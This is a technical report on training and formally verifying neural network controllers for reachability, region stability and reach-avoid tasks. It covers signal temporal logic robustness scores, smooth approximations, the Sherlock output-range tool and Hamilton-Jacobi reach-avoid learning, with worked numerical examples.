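# Training neural network controllers for reachability and region stability, and for worst-case robustness

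## What the controller must achieve, and how success is scored

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it, such as a steering angle for a car, rotor speeds for a drone, or a torque for a pendulum. In a neural network controller, the rule is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm sets. Much of the appeal is speed at run time, because a trained network needs only one evaluation per step. The usual alternative for complicated systems, model-predictive control (MPC), chooses each command by optimising over the next few steps of a model, and repeats the whole calculation at every step. Yaghoubi (2021), in *Optimization Based Verification and Synthesis for Safe Autonomy*, notes that this is hard to do in real time for systems with many state variables, and that storing precomputed answers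 in a table takes too much memory.

Nobody can tell what a network will do by reading its weights. A car that parks properly from a hundred starting positions may hit the wall from the next one. Researchers have therefore combined training with formal methods, which use exact specifications and proofs. In the 2018 paper *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues trained networks to bring a system into a target region and keep it there, then checked the result by proof. A year later, Yaghoubi and Fainekos trained networks to perform as well as possible from the worst starting state. Both approaches use the same few definitions.

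### Plant, network and closed loop

The physical system under control is the plant. A list of numbers, the state x(t), describes it at time step t, and the control input u(t) is the command it receives. A fixed rule f gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

As an example, a car rolls towards a parking bay, with one time step per second. Its state is its position p in metres and its speed v in metres per second, and the control input is its acceleration u. A simple model of its motion is p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t).

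The controller is a feedforward network: the state goes in, passes through a series of layers, and comes out as a control input. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function, for instance the ReLU, max(z, 0). Yaghoubi gives the last layer an S-shaped function scaled to the limits of the actuators, so that the network can never demand more braking than the brakes can deliver. If N(x, W) stands for the output of a network with weights W, the plant and the controller together form the closed loop:

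x(t+1) = f(x(t), N(x(t), W))

Once training has fixed W, each state determines the next, so the starting state determines the entire trajectory. All of this concerns a model of the plant. Dutta and colleagues use a neural network fitted to data as f, so a guarantee about their closed loop applies to a real machine only to the extent that the fit is accurate.

Two sets of states complete the problem definition. The initial set X₀ contains the states from which the controller must work, for example all positions between 0 and 2 m with speeds between 5 and 6 m/s. The target set T contains the states the system should reach, here the bay from 18 to 22 m.

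### Reaching, staying and avoiding

A closed loop has the reachability property if it eventually enters T from every starting state in X₀. In temporal logic, this is "eventually in T". Region stability is "eventually always in T", which means that from every starting state in X₀, the system stays in T from some time on.

Suppose the car starts at 0 m with a speed of 6 m/s, and the network brakes so that the car's positions at successive seconds are 0, 6, 12, 17, 21, 23 and 23 m. At t = 4 the car is in the bay. At t = 5 it has stopped one metre past the bay, and it will stay there if the network commands no further acceleration. From this starting state, the car reaches the target but does not stay in it.

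Region stability comes from the study of hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with switching between modes. Podelski and Wagner defined it in *Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (2006), using the example of a heating system. The heater should bring a temperature to between 20 and 25 degrees and keep it there, but its engine may overheat and cut out on the way, so the temperature climbs, drops and climbs again. Classical notions of stability refer to a single equilibrium point, which this system lacks; it keeps oscillating between the two limits, and that is acceptable. Podelski and Wagner used the name "region stability" in *A Method and a Tool for Automatic Verification of Region Stability* (2007), where they explained that a trajectory may enter and leave the region any number of times before it settles. The time it spends outside must be finite, but no single deadline has to hold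 for all trajectories.

Allowing trajectories to leave the region and return matters for systems such as a lightly damped pendulum, which swings through the neighbourhood of its rest position many times before it stays there. Podelski and Wagner call a region a strong attractor if every trajectory reaches it and never leaves after first entering. Dutta and colleagues use the weaker "eventually always" formula, although their wording, that the system should reach T and remain there, could suggest the stricter property.

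A reach-avoid specification requires the system to reach the target T without entering a set of unsafe states, whereas neither previous definition restricts the states it passes through on the way. Yaghoubi lists motion planning, multi-agent coordination and spacecraft autonomy among its uses. For the car, suppose there is a wall at 25 m, so every position from 25 m on is unsafe.

### Scoring a trajectory

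A true-or-false verdict gives training little information, because a car that stops one metre past the bay and a car that stops ten metres past it both fail. Training needs a numerical score that ranks the first car above the second.

Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on how numerical signals behave over time, supplies such a number. Its formulas start from predicates, which are comparisons such as p < 25, and join them with "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators that carry time bounds. G[a,b] means "always between a and b steps from now", and F[a,b] means "eventually, between a and b steps from now". There is also an "until" operator, which requires one condition to hold up to the moment at which another becomes true. The robustness score measures by what margin a trajectory satisfies a formula. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, a software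 library for computing and differentiating such scores, give the standard rules:

- A predicate μ(x) > c scores μ(x) − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score in its time window, and "eventually" the highest.

The car has six seconds to complete its reach-avoid task, which is written as G[0,6](p < 25) and F[0,6](|p − 20| < 2). The score for the safety predicate is 25 − p, the distance to the wall. The score for the goal predicate is 2 − |p − 20|, which is positive inside the bay.

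| Time t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position p (m) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 17 | 21 | 23 | 23 |
| Safety margin, 25 − p | 25 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal margin, 2 − \|p − 20\| | −18 | −12 | −6 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The score for "always safe" is the minimum of the safety row, 2. The score for "eventually in the bay" is the maximum of the goal row, 1. The formula joins them with "and", so the trajectory scores min(2, 1) = 1 and satisfies the specification by a margin of one metre. If the deadline for the bay were shortened to three seconds, the best goal margin in the window would be −1, and so would the whole score.

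The same table shows how scoring differs when the car must stay in the bay rather than just reach it. The formula F[0,3] G[0,3](|p − 20| < 2) requires the car to begin a three-second stretch in the bay within three seconds. To score it, we take the minimum over each possible stretch, then the maximum of those minima. The four minima are −18, −12, −6 and −1, so the score is −1. This formula needs 3 + 3 = 6 steps of trajectory, which is called its horizon. Region stability has no finite horizon because it requires the system to stay in the region for all future time, so a positive score on a finite simulation cannot establish it.

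Throughout, a positive score means the trajectory satisfies the specification, and a negative score means it doesn't. Authors differ on whether a score of exactly zero counts as success. Dutta and colleagues use the opposite sign. They describe the target set as the states with t(x) ≤ t₀ and score reachability as the minimum over time of t(x) − t₀, so a negative value means the specification is satisfied. With their convention, the car's score is −1 instead of the 1 in the table, and "eventually" becomes a minimum instead of a maximum.

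The size of the score is harder to interpret than its sign. Yaghoubi points out that, under the rules above, a predicate's score is the value of its function, which need not be a distance. Writing the bay as (p − 20)² < 4 describes the same set, but raises the goal margin at t = 4 to 3 and the score of the whole trajectory from 1 to 2. The wall, rather than the bay, now limits the score, so training would work on a different part of the trajectory. A formula that mixes metres with metres per second has the same problem from the start.

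The score also covers only the sampled instants, so it can miss a collision between them. If an obstacle blocks the lane between 18 and 20 m, a car at 17 m at one sample and 21 m at the next has driven through it, even though it was a metre clear at both samples.

The score above is for a single trajectory, but the specification must hold from every starting state in X₀. The worst-case robustness is the lowest score over these states, and worst-case training tries to raise it. If it is positive, the controller meets the specification from all of them.

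### Making the score differentiable

Training changes the weights step by step in the direction that improves the score, which is given by the derivative of the score with respect to the weights. The minimum and maximum leave the score continuous but not differentiable everywhere. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that the score is Lipschitz continuous if the predicates are, meaning that a small change in the trajectory changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The derivative does not exist where two samples tie for the lowest value, as the last two safety margins in the table do. Away from ties, it exists but depends on a single sample. For example, the car's score of 1 comes entirely from its position at t = 4, so the other six positions could shift slightly without changing it.

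The remedy is to replace both operations with smooth functions that come close to them. For the minimum of N numbers a₁, …, a_N the common choice is the log-sum-exp soft minimum:

softmin(a) = −(1/α) · ln(e^(−αa₁) + … + e^(−αa_N))

The positive number α sets the sharpness. The lowest number contributes the largest term, so the sum is at least that term and at most N times it. Taking logarithms shows that the soft minimum never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most ln(N)/α. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) proves this bound. The shortfall is greatest when all the numbers are equal. The derivative with respect to aᵢ is e^(−αaᵢ) divided by the sum of all such terms (the printed version lacks the minus signs), so every sample gets some weight and the lowest samples get the most. For the car's safety margins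 with α = 1, the derivative is 0.47 for each of the two samples at 2 m and 0.06 for the sample at 4 m.

The other replacement is an exponentially weighted average, which Dutta and colleagues use for the maximum in their reachability loss:

softmax(a) = (a₁e^(αa₁) + … + a_N e^(αa_N)) / (e^(αa₁) + … + e^(αa_N))

An average cannot exceed the largest of its terms, so this function lies at or below the true maximum. Reversing the signs of inputs and output turns either formula into its counterpart for the other operation, and also reverses the direction of the error. The car's numbers show all four cases:

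| | Exact | Log-sum-exp, α = 1 | Log-sum-exp, α = 10 | Weighted average, α = 1 | Weighted average, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe (minimum) | 2 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| Eventually in the bay (maximum) | 1 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Overestimating the score is dangerous because a failed trajectory can then count as a success. Suppose a car stops half a metre short of the bay and waits there for three samples. It never enters, but with α = 1 the log-sum-exp maximum is at least −0.5 + ln 3, or about 0.6, which counts as success. Gilpin and colleagues therefore pair the log-sum-exp minimum with the weighted-average maximum. Neither exceeds the exact value, so a positive smoothed score guarantees that the sampled trajectory satisfies the formula, provided that "not" applies only to predicates. However, this pairing can also greatly lower the score of a trajectory that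 succeeds. With α = 1 throughout, including the outer "and", it cuts the successful car's score from 1 to 0.05. Yaghoubi uses log-sum-exp for both operations and gets the guarantee by requiring the smoothed score to exceed the largest possible error.

The weighted average has a negative derivative with respect to any term far enough below the average. In the example with α = 1, moving the car slightly closer to the bay at t = 3 therefore lowers the smoothed score. The function is also not concave in general, although Dutta and colleagues describe it as concave. For the two numbers z and 0, it equals z/(1 + e^(−αz)), which curves upwards around zero.

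A large α reduces all these errors, but the derivative again concentrates on one or two samples. Kapoor and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which is to start with a small α and raise it during training. This is harder for long tasks, because the error bound grows with the number of samples, N. Guaranteeing an error below one centimetre for a soft minimum over 1,000 samples takes an α of about 690. One can also subtract ln(N)/α from the log-sum-exp maximum so that it never errs on the high side, but Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, found that less of the gradient then falls on the violating samples as tasks get longer. On a simulated robot arm, that share dropped from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds. Their replacement gives zero weight to samples beyond a threshold. It kept the share at 1, and its error bound does not grow with N. A follow-up,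 Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation*, used those zeros to make some optimisations up to 27 times faster. Both papers optimise command sequences directly and train no network, so the gain for neural network controllers is plausible but untested there.

### Training, falsification and verification

Training adjusts the weights to raise the score on a finite sample of starting states. Falsification keeps the weights fixed and searches for a trajectory that violates the specification. For the closed loop above, this means searching for a starting state with a negative score. Verification proves that no such state exists anywhere in X₀, usually by computing an over-approximation, a simple set such as a box that is guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can be in at a given step.

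Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024) state in *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks* that training alone does not guarantee the specification for all starting states, however good the scores on the sample. Falsification can refute a controller by finding one violating start, but it cannot prove the controller correct, because the search may have missed a violation. A successful proof covers every start, but a failed one may mean either that the controller violates the specification or that the computed bounds are too loose. For example, if the car's true positions at some step lie between 18.5 and 21.5 m and the computed box runs from 17.5 to 22.5 m, the proof that the car is in the bay at that step fails because the box extends outside the bay, even though all the true positions are inside it.

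## Training for reachability and region stability on simulated trajectories

Dutta and colleagues address plants for which engineers have measurements but no reliable equations. They model the plant with a neural network, so the closed loop is a larger neural network, and both the training and the proof rely on this.

### Unrolling the closed loop

Dutta and colleagues take over from MPC the idea of minimising a cost over the next k steps, but do the optimising during training instead of at run time. The optimiser no longer chooses each command freely. All k commands come from the same network with the same weights W, so the cost measures what the controller will actually do. One round of training runs as follows:

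1. Draw a batch of about 50 starting states from X₀.
2. From each one, apply the controller network and the plant network in turn, k times, to get the states x(1), …, x(k) and the commands u(0), …, u(k−1).
3. Compute the cost of each trajectory and add up the costs of the batch.
4. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to W by backpropagation and take one step of gradient descent. The weights of the plant network stay fixed.

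The next round uses a fresh batch. The gradient has to allow for the fact that every weight acts at every step. If S(t) is the derivative of the state x(t) with respect to the weights, then S(0) = 0 and

S(t+1) = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂N/∂x) · S(t) + ∂f/∂u · ∂N/∂W

The last term is the direct effect of the weights on the command at step t. The bracketed expression carries forward their effect through earlier commands. Backpropagation multiplies the same factors starting from the last step, which takes less computation when there is a single cost and thousands of weights. Software such as TensorFlow does this automatically.

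The repeated multiplication makes long horizons difficult. If the closed loop doubles small differences at every step, the influence of the first command grows about a thousandfold over ten steps. If it halves them, the influence shrinks by the same factor, and the first command hardly affects the late part of the cost. But with a short horizon, the cost covers only the k steps after a state in X₀, so a closed loop that runs longer can enter states that never came up in training.

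Dutta and colleagues describe their method as reinforcement learning with the cost as the reward. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the effect of a command by trial and error, but theirs passes the gradient through the plant model. Later work uses the same loop. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023) applies it to general STL formulas, with a network that outputs a whole sequence of commands. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) also backpropagates through a small optimisation problem that enforces constraints on each command.

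### A cost for reaching the target

Write dᵢ for t(x(i)) − t₀, the amount by which the state at step i lies outside T, negative if it is inside. Dutta and colleagues' reachability score is then the smallest dᵢ. For training, they replace this minimum with the negated soft maximum of the negated values, using the exponentially weighted average from the previous section. After the signs cancel, the cost is

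reachCost = (d₀e^(−αd₀) + … + d_k e^(−αd_k)) / (e^(−αd₀) + … + e^(−αd_k))

This is a weighted average of the dᵢ, with the largest weight on the state deepest inside T or, if none is inside, the state closest to it. Suppose a car starts 3 m outside its parking bay. It is 1 m outside after one step and 0.5 m inside after two, then leaves again and ends 0.2 m outside. The table shows how each state contributes to the reachability cost and to the stability cost explained below.

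| Step i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dᵢ | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weight in reachCost, α = 5 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.970 | 0.029 |
| Term in stabilityCost, exact maximum | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Term in stabilityCost, soft maximum, α = 5 | 9.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The weighted average is −0.479, close to the exact minimum of −0.5. Since an average never falls below its lowest term, a negative reachCost guarantees that the simulated trajectory entered T. If reachCost is positive, the trajectory may or may not have entered T. For example, with the values 0.1, −0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, the car enters the bay by 5 cm, but the cost at α = 5 is 0.038.

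Here too, the weighted average pushes some states the wrong way. Moving the last state from 0.2 to 0.3 m outside the bay improves the cost from −0.479 to −0.485. According to the derivative given by Gilpin and colleagues, this happens to every state whose dᵢ exceeds reachCost + 1/α, which is −0.279 in the example. The cost pulls the state at step 2 deeper into the bay about fifteen times as strongly, so the effect does little harm when the task is only to reach the target. But the cost does not reward the car for staying there.

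### A cost for staying in the target

One candidate for region stability is the robustness score of "eventually always in T". With Dutta and colleagues' sign convention, this score is the smallest, over all steps i, of the maximum dⱼ from step i to the end of the trajectory. On a finite trajectory it always equals the last value, d_k, whatever the earlier values, because this maximum can only fall or stay the same as i increases. In the example the score is 0.2.

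The simpler cost that they propose gives training more to work with:

stabilityCost = max(d₀, 0)² + max(d₁, 0)² + … + max(d_k, 0)²

Each step outside T adds a penalty that grows with the square of dᵢ, so a controller lowers the cost by entering T early and staying there. In the example, the sum is 9 + 1 + 0 + 0.04 = 10.04. Dutta and colleagues replace max with a soft maximum, which gives 10.01 at α = 5.

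Every trajectory that starts outside T has a positive stabilityCost, whatever the controller's weights, because the starting state alone contributes to it (9 of the 10.04 in the example). A cost of zero therefore does not separate success from failure. A lower cost also does not always mean a better trajectory. A car with the values 3, 2, 1, −0.5 and −0.5 enters the bay and stays there to the end, at a cost of 14, while a car with the values 3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 stops 10 cm outside, at a cost of 9.04. The stability cost is useful for training, but a robustness score or an attempted proof is a better way to check whether a controller works.

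The soft maximum may also cause states to settle on the boundary of T instead of in its interior. The smoothed penalty is exactly zero on the boundary, rises slightly just inside, and then falls back towards zero deeper in the set. At α = 5 the rise peaks at 0.003, about a quarter of a unit inside. This effect is tiny, but little else acts on a state once it is near the boundary. Training with a slightly smaller target than the specification requires would leave some margin.

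### The price of control effort

To encourage gentle control, Dutta and colleagues add the sum of the squared commands, ‖u(0)‖² + … + ‖u(k−1)‖², to either cost. Their formula weights this sum and the reachability cost equally, although the two usually have different units, and their relative weight can determine whether the controller reaches the target at all.

A point on a line obeys x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), starts at 3 and should reach the interval from −1 to 1 within three steps. Three moves of ⅔ towards the interval bring it to the edge, with an effort of 1.33 and an exact reachability cost of 0, for a total of 1.33. Three moves of ½ leave it at 1.5, with an effort of 0.75 and a reachability cost of 0.5, for a total of 1.25. Minimising the total therefore favours the controller that misses the target. If the weight on effort is halved, the best plan is three moves of 1, which take the point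 to the centre of the target. When a trained controller stops just short of its target, the weight on control effort is one of the first things to check.

### Enclosing all the states the system can reach

Because the training loss is a sum, it can be low even when the controller fails on one state in the batch. For the proof, Dutta and colleagues compute over-approximations X₁, X₂, … of the sets of states the closed loop can reach after one step, two steps and so on.

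For ReLU networks the exact set is a union of polyhedra (flat-sided regions), and the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Dutta and colleagues enclose the union in one template polyhedron, whose sides have directions chosen in advance, so only their positions must be computed. Sankaranarayanan, Dang and Ivančić (2008), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Hybrid Systems Using Template Polyhedra*, illustrate the choice of directions with a circle. If the template has only horizontal and vertical sides, the smallest enclosure is a square with 27% more area than the circle. Adding diagonal sides gives an octagon with only 5% more area than the circle. The better fit takes more computation, because each side requires its own optimisation problem at every step. With four state variables, a box has 8 sides and the corresponding octagonal template has 32.

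The optimisation problem for a side is to find how far the next state can lie in that direction, over all current states in the set. This amounts to finding the largest output of a neural network over a polyhedron of inputs, which is the job of a tool called Sherlock. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, explain how it works. For a neuron with input a and output z = max(a, 0), Sherlock introduces a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, a sufficiently large constant M, and four linear constraints:

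z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ a + Mb, z ≤ M(1 − b)

If b = 0, the constraints force z = a, which is possible only when a ≥ 0. If b = 1, they force z = 0, which is possible only when a ≤ 0. Together, the constraints for all neurons represent the network exactly, so finding its largest output becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Standard solvers solve it by branching on the 0-or-1 variables, but their running time can grow exponentially.

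Sherlock reduces the branching by alternating between fast gradient ascent and the slow solver. Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.05 and gradient ascent from a random input gets stuck at an output of 4.20. The solver then searches for an input with an output of at least 4.25. If it finds one at 4.60, gradient ascent continues from there and might reach 4.80. Suppose the solver then proves that no input has an output of at least 4.85. Sherlock returns 4.85 as the upper bound, and the true maximum lies between 4.80 and 4.85. The procedure always terminates because each successful solver call raises the best known output by at least ε.

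Network size is a poor predictor of how long this takes. In single-core tests, a network with 3,822 neurons took almost six hours, while one with 6,845 neurons took less than four minutes. For the larger network, the first gradient ascent found the maximum, and the solver confirmed it without branching. Without the gradient search, the same solver ran out of time on both networks.

Sherlock can also bound the state several steps ahead in a single calculation by treating several copies of the closed loop as one deep network. Dutta and colleagues call this acceleration. It avoids enclosing the states at the steps in between, but requires solving a much larger optimisation problem.

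### Proving that the system reaches the target

The reachability check removes from each set the states that lie in T, since trajectories through those states have already satisfied the specification. It then computes where the remaining states can go next. If no states remain after some step, every trajectory has visited T. If some states still remain after a preset number of steps, the check ends inconclusively.

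Suppose a closed loop halves x at each step, the starting states run from 2 to 8, and the target is the interval from −1 to 1. After one step the states lie between 1 and 4, and the check keeps those above 1. After two steps the remaining states lie between 0.5 and 2, and the check again keeps those above 1. After three steps the remaining states all lie between 0.5 and 1, which is inside the target, so the proof is complete.

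*Sherlock*, by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, mentions a simpler sufficient condition, that an entire computed set lies inside T at some step. Removing states as they enter T proves reachability for more closed loops, including one in which one trajectory crosses T at step 2 and another at step 5, even if the first has left again by then. The remaining set is generally not a template polyhedron, however, so an implementation has to enclose it in one or split it into several.

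### Proving that the system stays there

For region stability the proof has to cover infinitely many steps with finitely many sets, which calls for an induction. The proof needs two numbers, k and l, for which both of these conditions hold:

- X(k+l) lies inside X(k).
- All the sets from X(k) to X(k+l) lie inside T.

Every trajectory is in X(k) at step k. By the first condition, it is in X(k) again l steps later and, by the same argument, every l steps after that. By the second condition, it is inside T at all the steps in between. Dutta and colleagues start from k = l = 1 and try larger values until the test succeeds.

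The sets after X(k) must cover everything the closed loop can reach from the whole of X(k), including extra states that are in X(k) only because the enclosure is loose. The algorithm in the paper is therefore correct to start the second calculation from X(k). Computing X(k+l) by unrolling the closed loop directly from X₀ would give a tighter set, but a trajectory that returns to X(k) may land on one of the extra states, and the tighter set leaves out where it goes from there.

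The test at the end of that algorithm appears to contain a slip. As printed, it requires X(k) to lie inside T and X(k+l) to lie inside X(l), but the last set should be X(k). For example, suppose the target is the interval from −1 to 1, and a closed loop goes from 2 to 0, then to 5, where it stays. With k = 1 and l = 2, X(1) contains only 0, which is in the target, and X(2) and X(3) both contain only 5. The printed test therefore passes, although the system leaves the target after one step and never returns.

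When l is greater than 1, correcting the subscript is not enough, because the printed test does not check that the intermediate sets also lie inside T. For example, a system that alternates between 0 and 5 returns to the same set every two steps but spends half its time outside the target.

A successful induction proves slightly more than region stability, because k is a deadline that holds for all trajectories. In an example from Podelski and Wagner, a variable x starts at any positive value and falls at a constant rate, and the region to reach is x ≤ 0. Every trajectory reaches the region and stays there, but the time it takes grows with the starting value, which has no upper bound, so no single k works for all trajectories. In practice, the initial set is usually bounded.

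### How loose the computed sets can become

Sherlock's bounds are off by at most ε in one step. Dutta and colleagues claim in a lemma that the error after i steps is at most iε. This is not true in general, because the next step can magnify existing error.

Let the closed loop be x → 2x, with starting states from 0 to 1. The true upper limit is 2 after one step and 4 after two. If Sherlock returns 2 + ε for the first step, the second step doubles this to 4 + 2ε and may add another ε. The error is then 3ε, where the lemma allows 2ε. After ten steps it can reach 1,023ε instead of 10ε. For a system with one state variable that stretches distances by a factor of at most L per step, the error after i steps can be as large as

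ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(i−1))

This sum stays within iε if L is at most 1, so the lemma needs a closed loop that does not expand distances. If L is ½, the error never exceeds 2ε. Training a controller does not guarantee a non-expanding closed loop, since the loop can converge to its target in the long run and still move neighbouring states apart for a few steps.

With two or more state variables, the lemma can fail even when the closed loop contracts and Sherlock makes no error. For example, the rule that takes (x, y) to ((x + y)/2, (y − x)/2) rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks all distances by about 29%. If the starting states fill the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, the true set after one step is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the smallest box around the diamond is the original square. Boxes computed one step at a time therefore never shrink, while the true set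 halves in width every two steps. This is the wrapping effect, in which each new enclosure adds states that the system cannot reach and the next step propagates them. In this example, it can be avoided by using a template that includes the diagonals, which describes the diamond exactly, or by unrolling two steps at once, which skips the first box.

For the same reason, finer templates and a smaller ε do not always lead to the exact convex hull of the reachable states, although Dutta and colleagues suggest that they do. If the reachable set is not convex, its convex hull contains unreachable states, and their successors can lie outside the convex hull of the next reachable set.

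This can make the proof fail for a good controller, and in practice it does so quickly, but it does not make a successful proof wrong. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) combined Sherlock's output ranges with a differential equation solver on a mechanical system with four state variables. Starting from a box only 0.01 wide in each variable, the sets became too large to use after two control steps. Some later methods, such as the one in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), preserve more of the relation between state and command. Others, such as the one in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), add calculations that run backwards from the target.

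### Results on seven benchmarks

Dutta and colleagues trained controllers for seven nonlinear systems from the literature and proved that the controlled systems converge to a target set around the origin. The table gives the size of the combined plant and controller network for a single step, the number of steps Sherlock handled in one calculation, and the running times on a 24-core server.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps at once, reachable sets | Time, reachable sets | Steps at once, target set | Time, stability of target set |
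|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 269 | 1 | 7.5 s | 2 | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 2 | 421 | 2 | 2 min 25 s | 2 | 1 min 3 s |
| 3 | 3 | 778 | 2 | 2 min 33 s | 5 | 3 min 10 s |
| 4 | 3 | 478 | 1 | 48 s | 3 | 18 s |
| 5 | 3 | 425 | 5 | 63 min 6 s | 16 | 111 min 45 s |
| 6 | 3 | 762 | 2 | 16 min 25 s | 4 | 9 min 19 s |
| 7 | 4 | 731 | 3 | 19 min 42 s | 8 | 22 min 1 s |

The fifth benchmark has one of the smaller networks but took by far the longest, nearly three hours in all. It also needed the most unrolling, with sixteen copies of its 425 neurons forming a network of about 6,800.

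The target-set columns suggest that the experiments proved stability by showing that T maps into itself after between 2 and 16 steps. The paper does not report whether the sets at the intermediate steps also stayed inside T. Without that check, the result for the fifth benchmark would establish only that the system is in the target at every sixteenth step. Anyone who repeats the method should add the check, which requires bounds for those steps too.

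The data for the plant networks came from simulations of known differential equations, so each fitted network could have been compared with the true equations, but the paper gives no bound on the difference.

The running times also depend on the size of the set of starting states that the proof covers. The conference paper leaves the description of its benchmarks to an extended version, but *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* analyzes a comparable system with three state variables. The controller learned to imitate an MPC scheme's commands at states sampled from a cube with sides of length 1. The reachable sets started from a cube with sides of 0.05 and ended inside a target cube with sides of 0.1. Covering the whole training region with cubes the size of the starting one would take 8,000 separate calculations, and that number grows exponentially with the number of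 state variables.

Dutta and colleagues name three limitations of their method: its templates allow only flat sides, they developed it only for reachability and region stability, and a failed proof yields no new training data. The last is the most serious for someone who has to produce a working controller, because the user does not know which starting states to train on next and can only change the network, the cost function or the horizon and start again. A year later, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Demo Abstract*, addressed this limitation by searching for real trajectories that violate the specification and adding them to the training samples.

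## Adding safety: training controllers to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states

The cost functions used by Dutta and colleagues reward a controller for reaching the target and staying there, but not for avoiding a wall on the way. Training on the robustness score of the whole reach-avoid specification accounts for safety too, but a weight update can improve this score while making a trajectory unsafe. The score is the smaller of a safety margin and a goal margin, so its gradient depends only on the smaller one. Suppose a trajectory has a safety margin of 0.4 and a goal margin of −0.2, so its score is −0.2. An update that raises the goal margin by 0.1 and lowers the safety margin by 0.5 leaves both at −0.1, which improves the score but sends the trajectory into the unsafe set.

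A soft minimum gives the safety margin a little influence. With the log-sum-exp formula, the margin's share of the derivative in this example is 5% at α = 5 and 0.25% at α = 10. Yaghoubi trained controllers on robustness scores and found it difficult to get a robust closed loop from this reward alone.

Most reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, with a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for entering an unsafe state. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a point that moves upwards at constant speed and can steer only sideways, past three obstacles, to a target box. With a bonus of 1, a penalty of 1 worked reasonably well, while a penalty of 0.1 made learning much slower. Even with a penalty of 1, trajectories often passed close to the obstacles, because near misses carried no penalty.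 When two thin obstacles blocked the way, controllers trained on the sum failed from many starting points below them. A different objective, which Hsu and colleagues took from control theory, gave the right outcome from almost every starting point.

### A value for every state

Let goal(x) and safe(x) be the goal and safety margins of state x. Each possible arrival time gives a number, the smaller of the trajectory's goal margin at that time and its lowest safety margin up to then. The trajectory's score is the highest of these numbers. The reach-avoid value V(x) is the best score that any sequence of commands can achieve from x, so it is positive exactly when the system can get from x to the target without entering an unsafe state.

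The value satisfies a recursion, in which x′ is the next state under the best command:

V(x) = min( safe(x), max( goal(x), V(x′) ) )

The system can either count as having arrived at x, which is worth goal(x), or carry on, which is worth V(x′). In both cases the score cannot exceed the safety margin at x. For a trajectory of three states, the calculation runs backwards from the last:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
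|---|---|---|---|
| goal(x) | −1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| safe(x) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| V(x) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At step 2 there is no next state, so the value is min(0.4, 0.3) = 0.3. At step 1 it is min(0.1, max(−0.2, 0.3)) = 0.1, because the system passes close to an unsafe state. At step 0 it is min(0.5, max(−1, 0.1)) = 0.1.

A network that learns V gets a training target at every state. In the example, the goal margin sets the target at step 2 and the safety margin sets it at step 1, so both requirements affect training, whereas a single score for the whole trajectory can leave one out.

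The recursion comes from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, a branch of control theory that computes such values by solving a partial differential equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per state variable, five variables require ten billion values, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five variables. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) replaced the grid with reinforcement learning for problems that involve only safety, and Hsu and colleagues extended the approach to reach-avoid problems. Their algorithm samples transitions from x to x′, evaluates the right-hand side of the recursion with the current network, and moves the network's output at x towards the result.

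This can go wrong without a further change, because the recursion may have many solutions. Take a parked car that is safe but outside its bay, with safe(x) = 1 and goal(x) = −1. If the best command is to stay parked, then x′ = x, and every number from −1 to 1 satisfies the recursion. A network could settle on 0.5, which would mean success, although the car never reaches the bay. Hsu and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With this report's signs, the new recursion is

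V(x) = (1 − γ) · min( safe(x), goal(x) ) + γ · min( safe(x), max( goal(x), V(x′) ) )

It treats the trajectory as if it ended at each step with probability 1 − γ. For the parked car, the only solution is now the correct value, −1.

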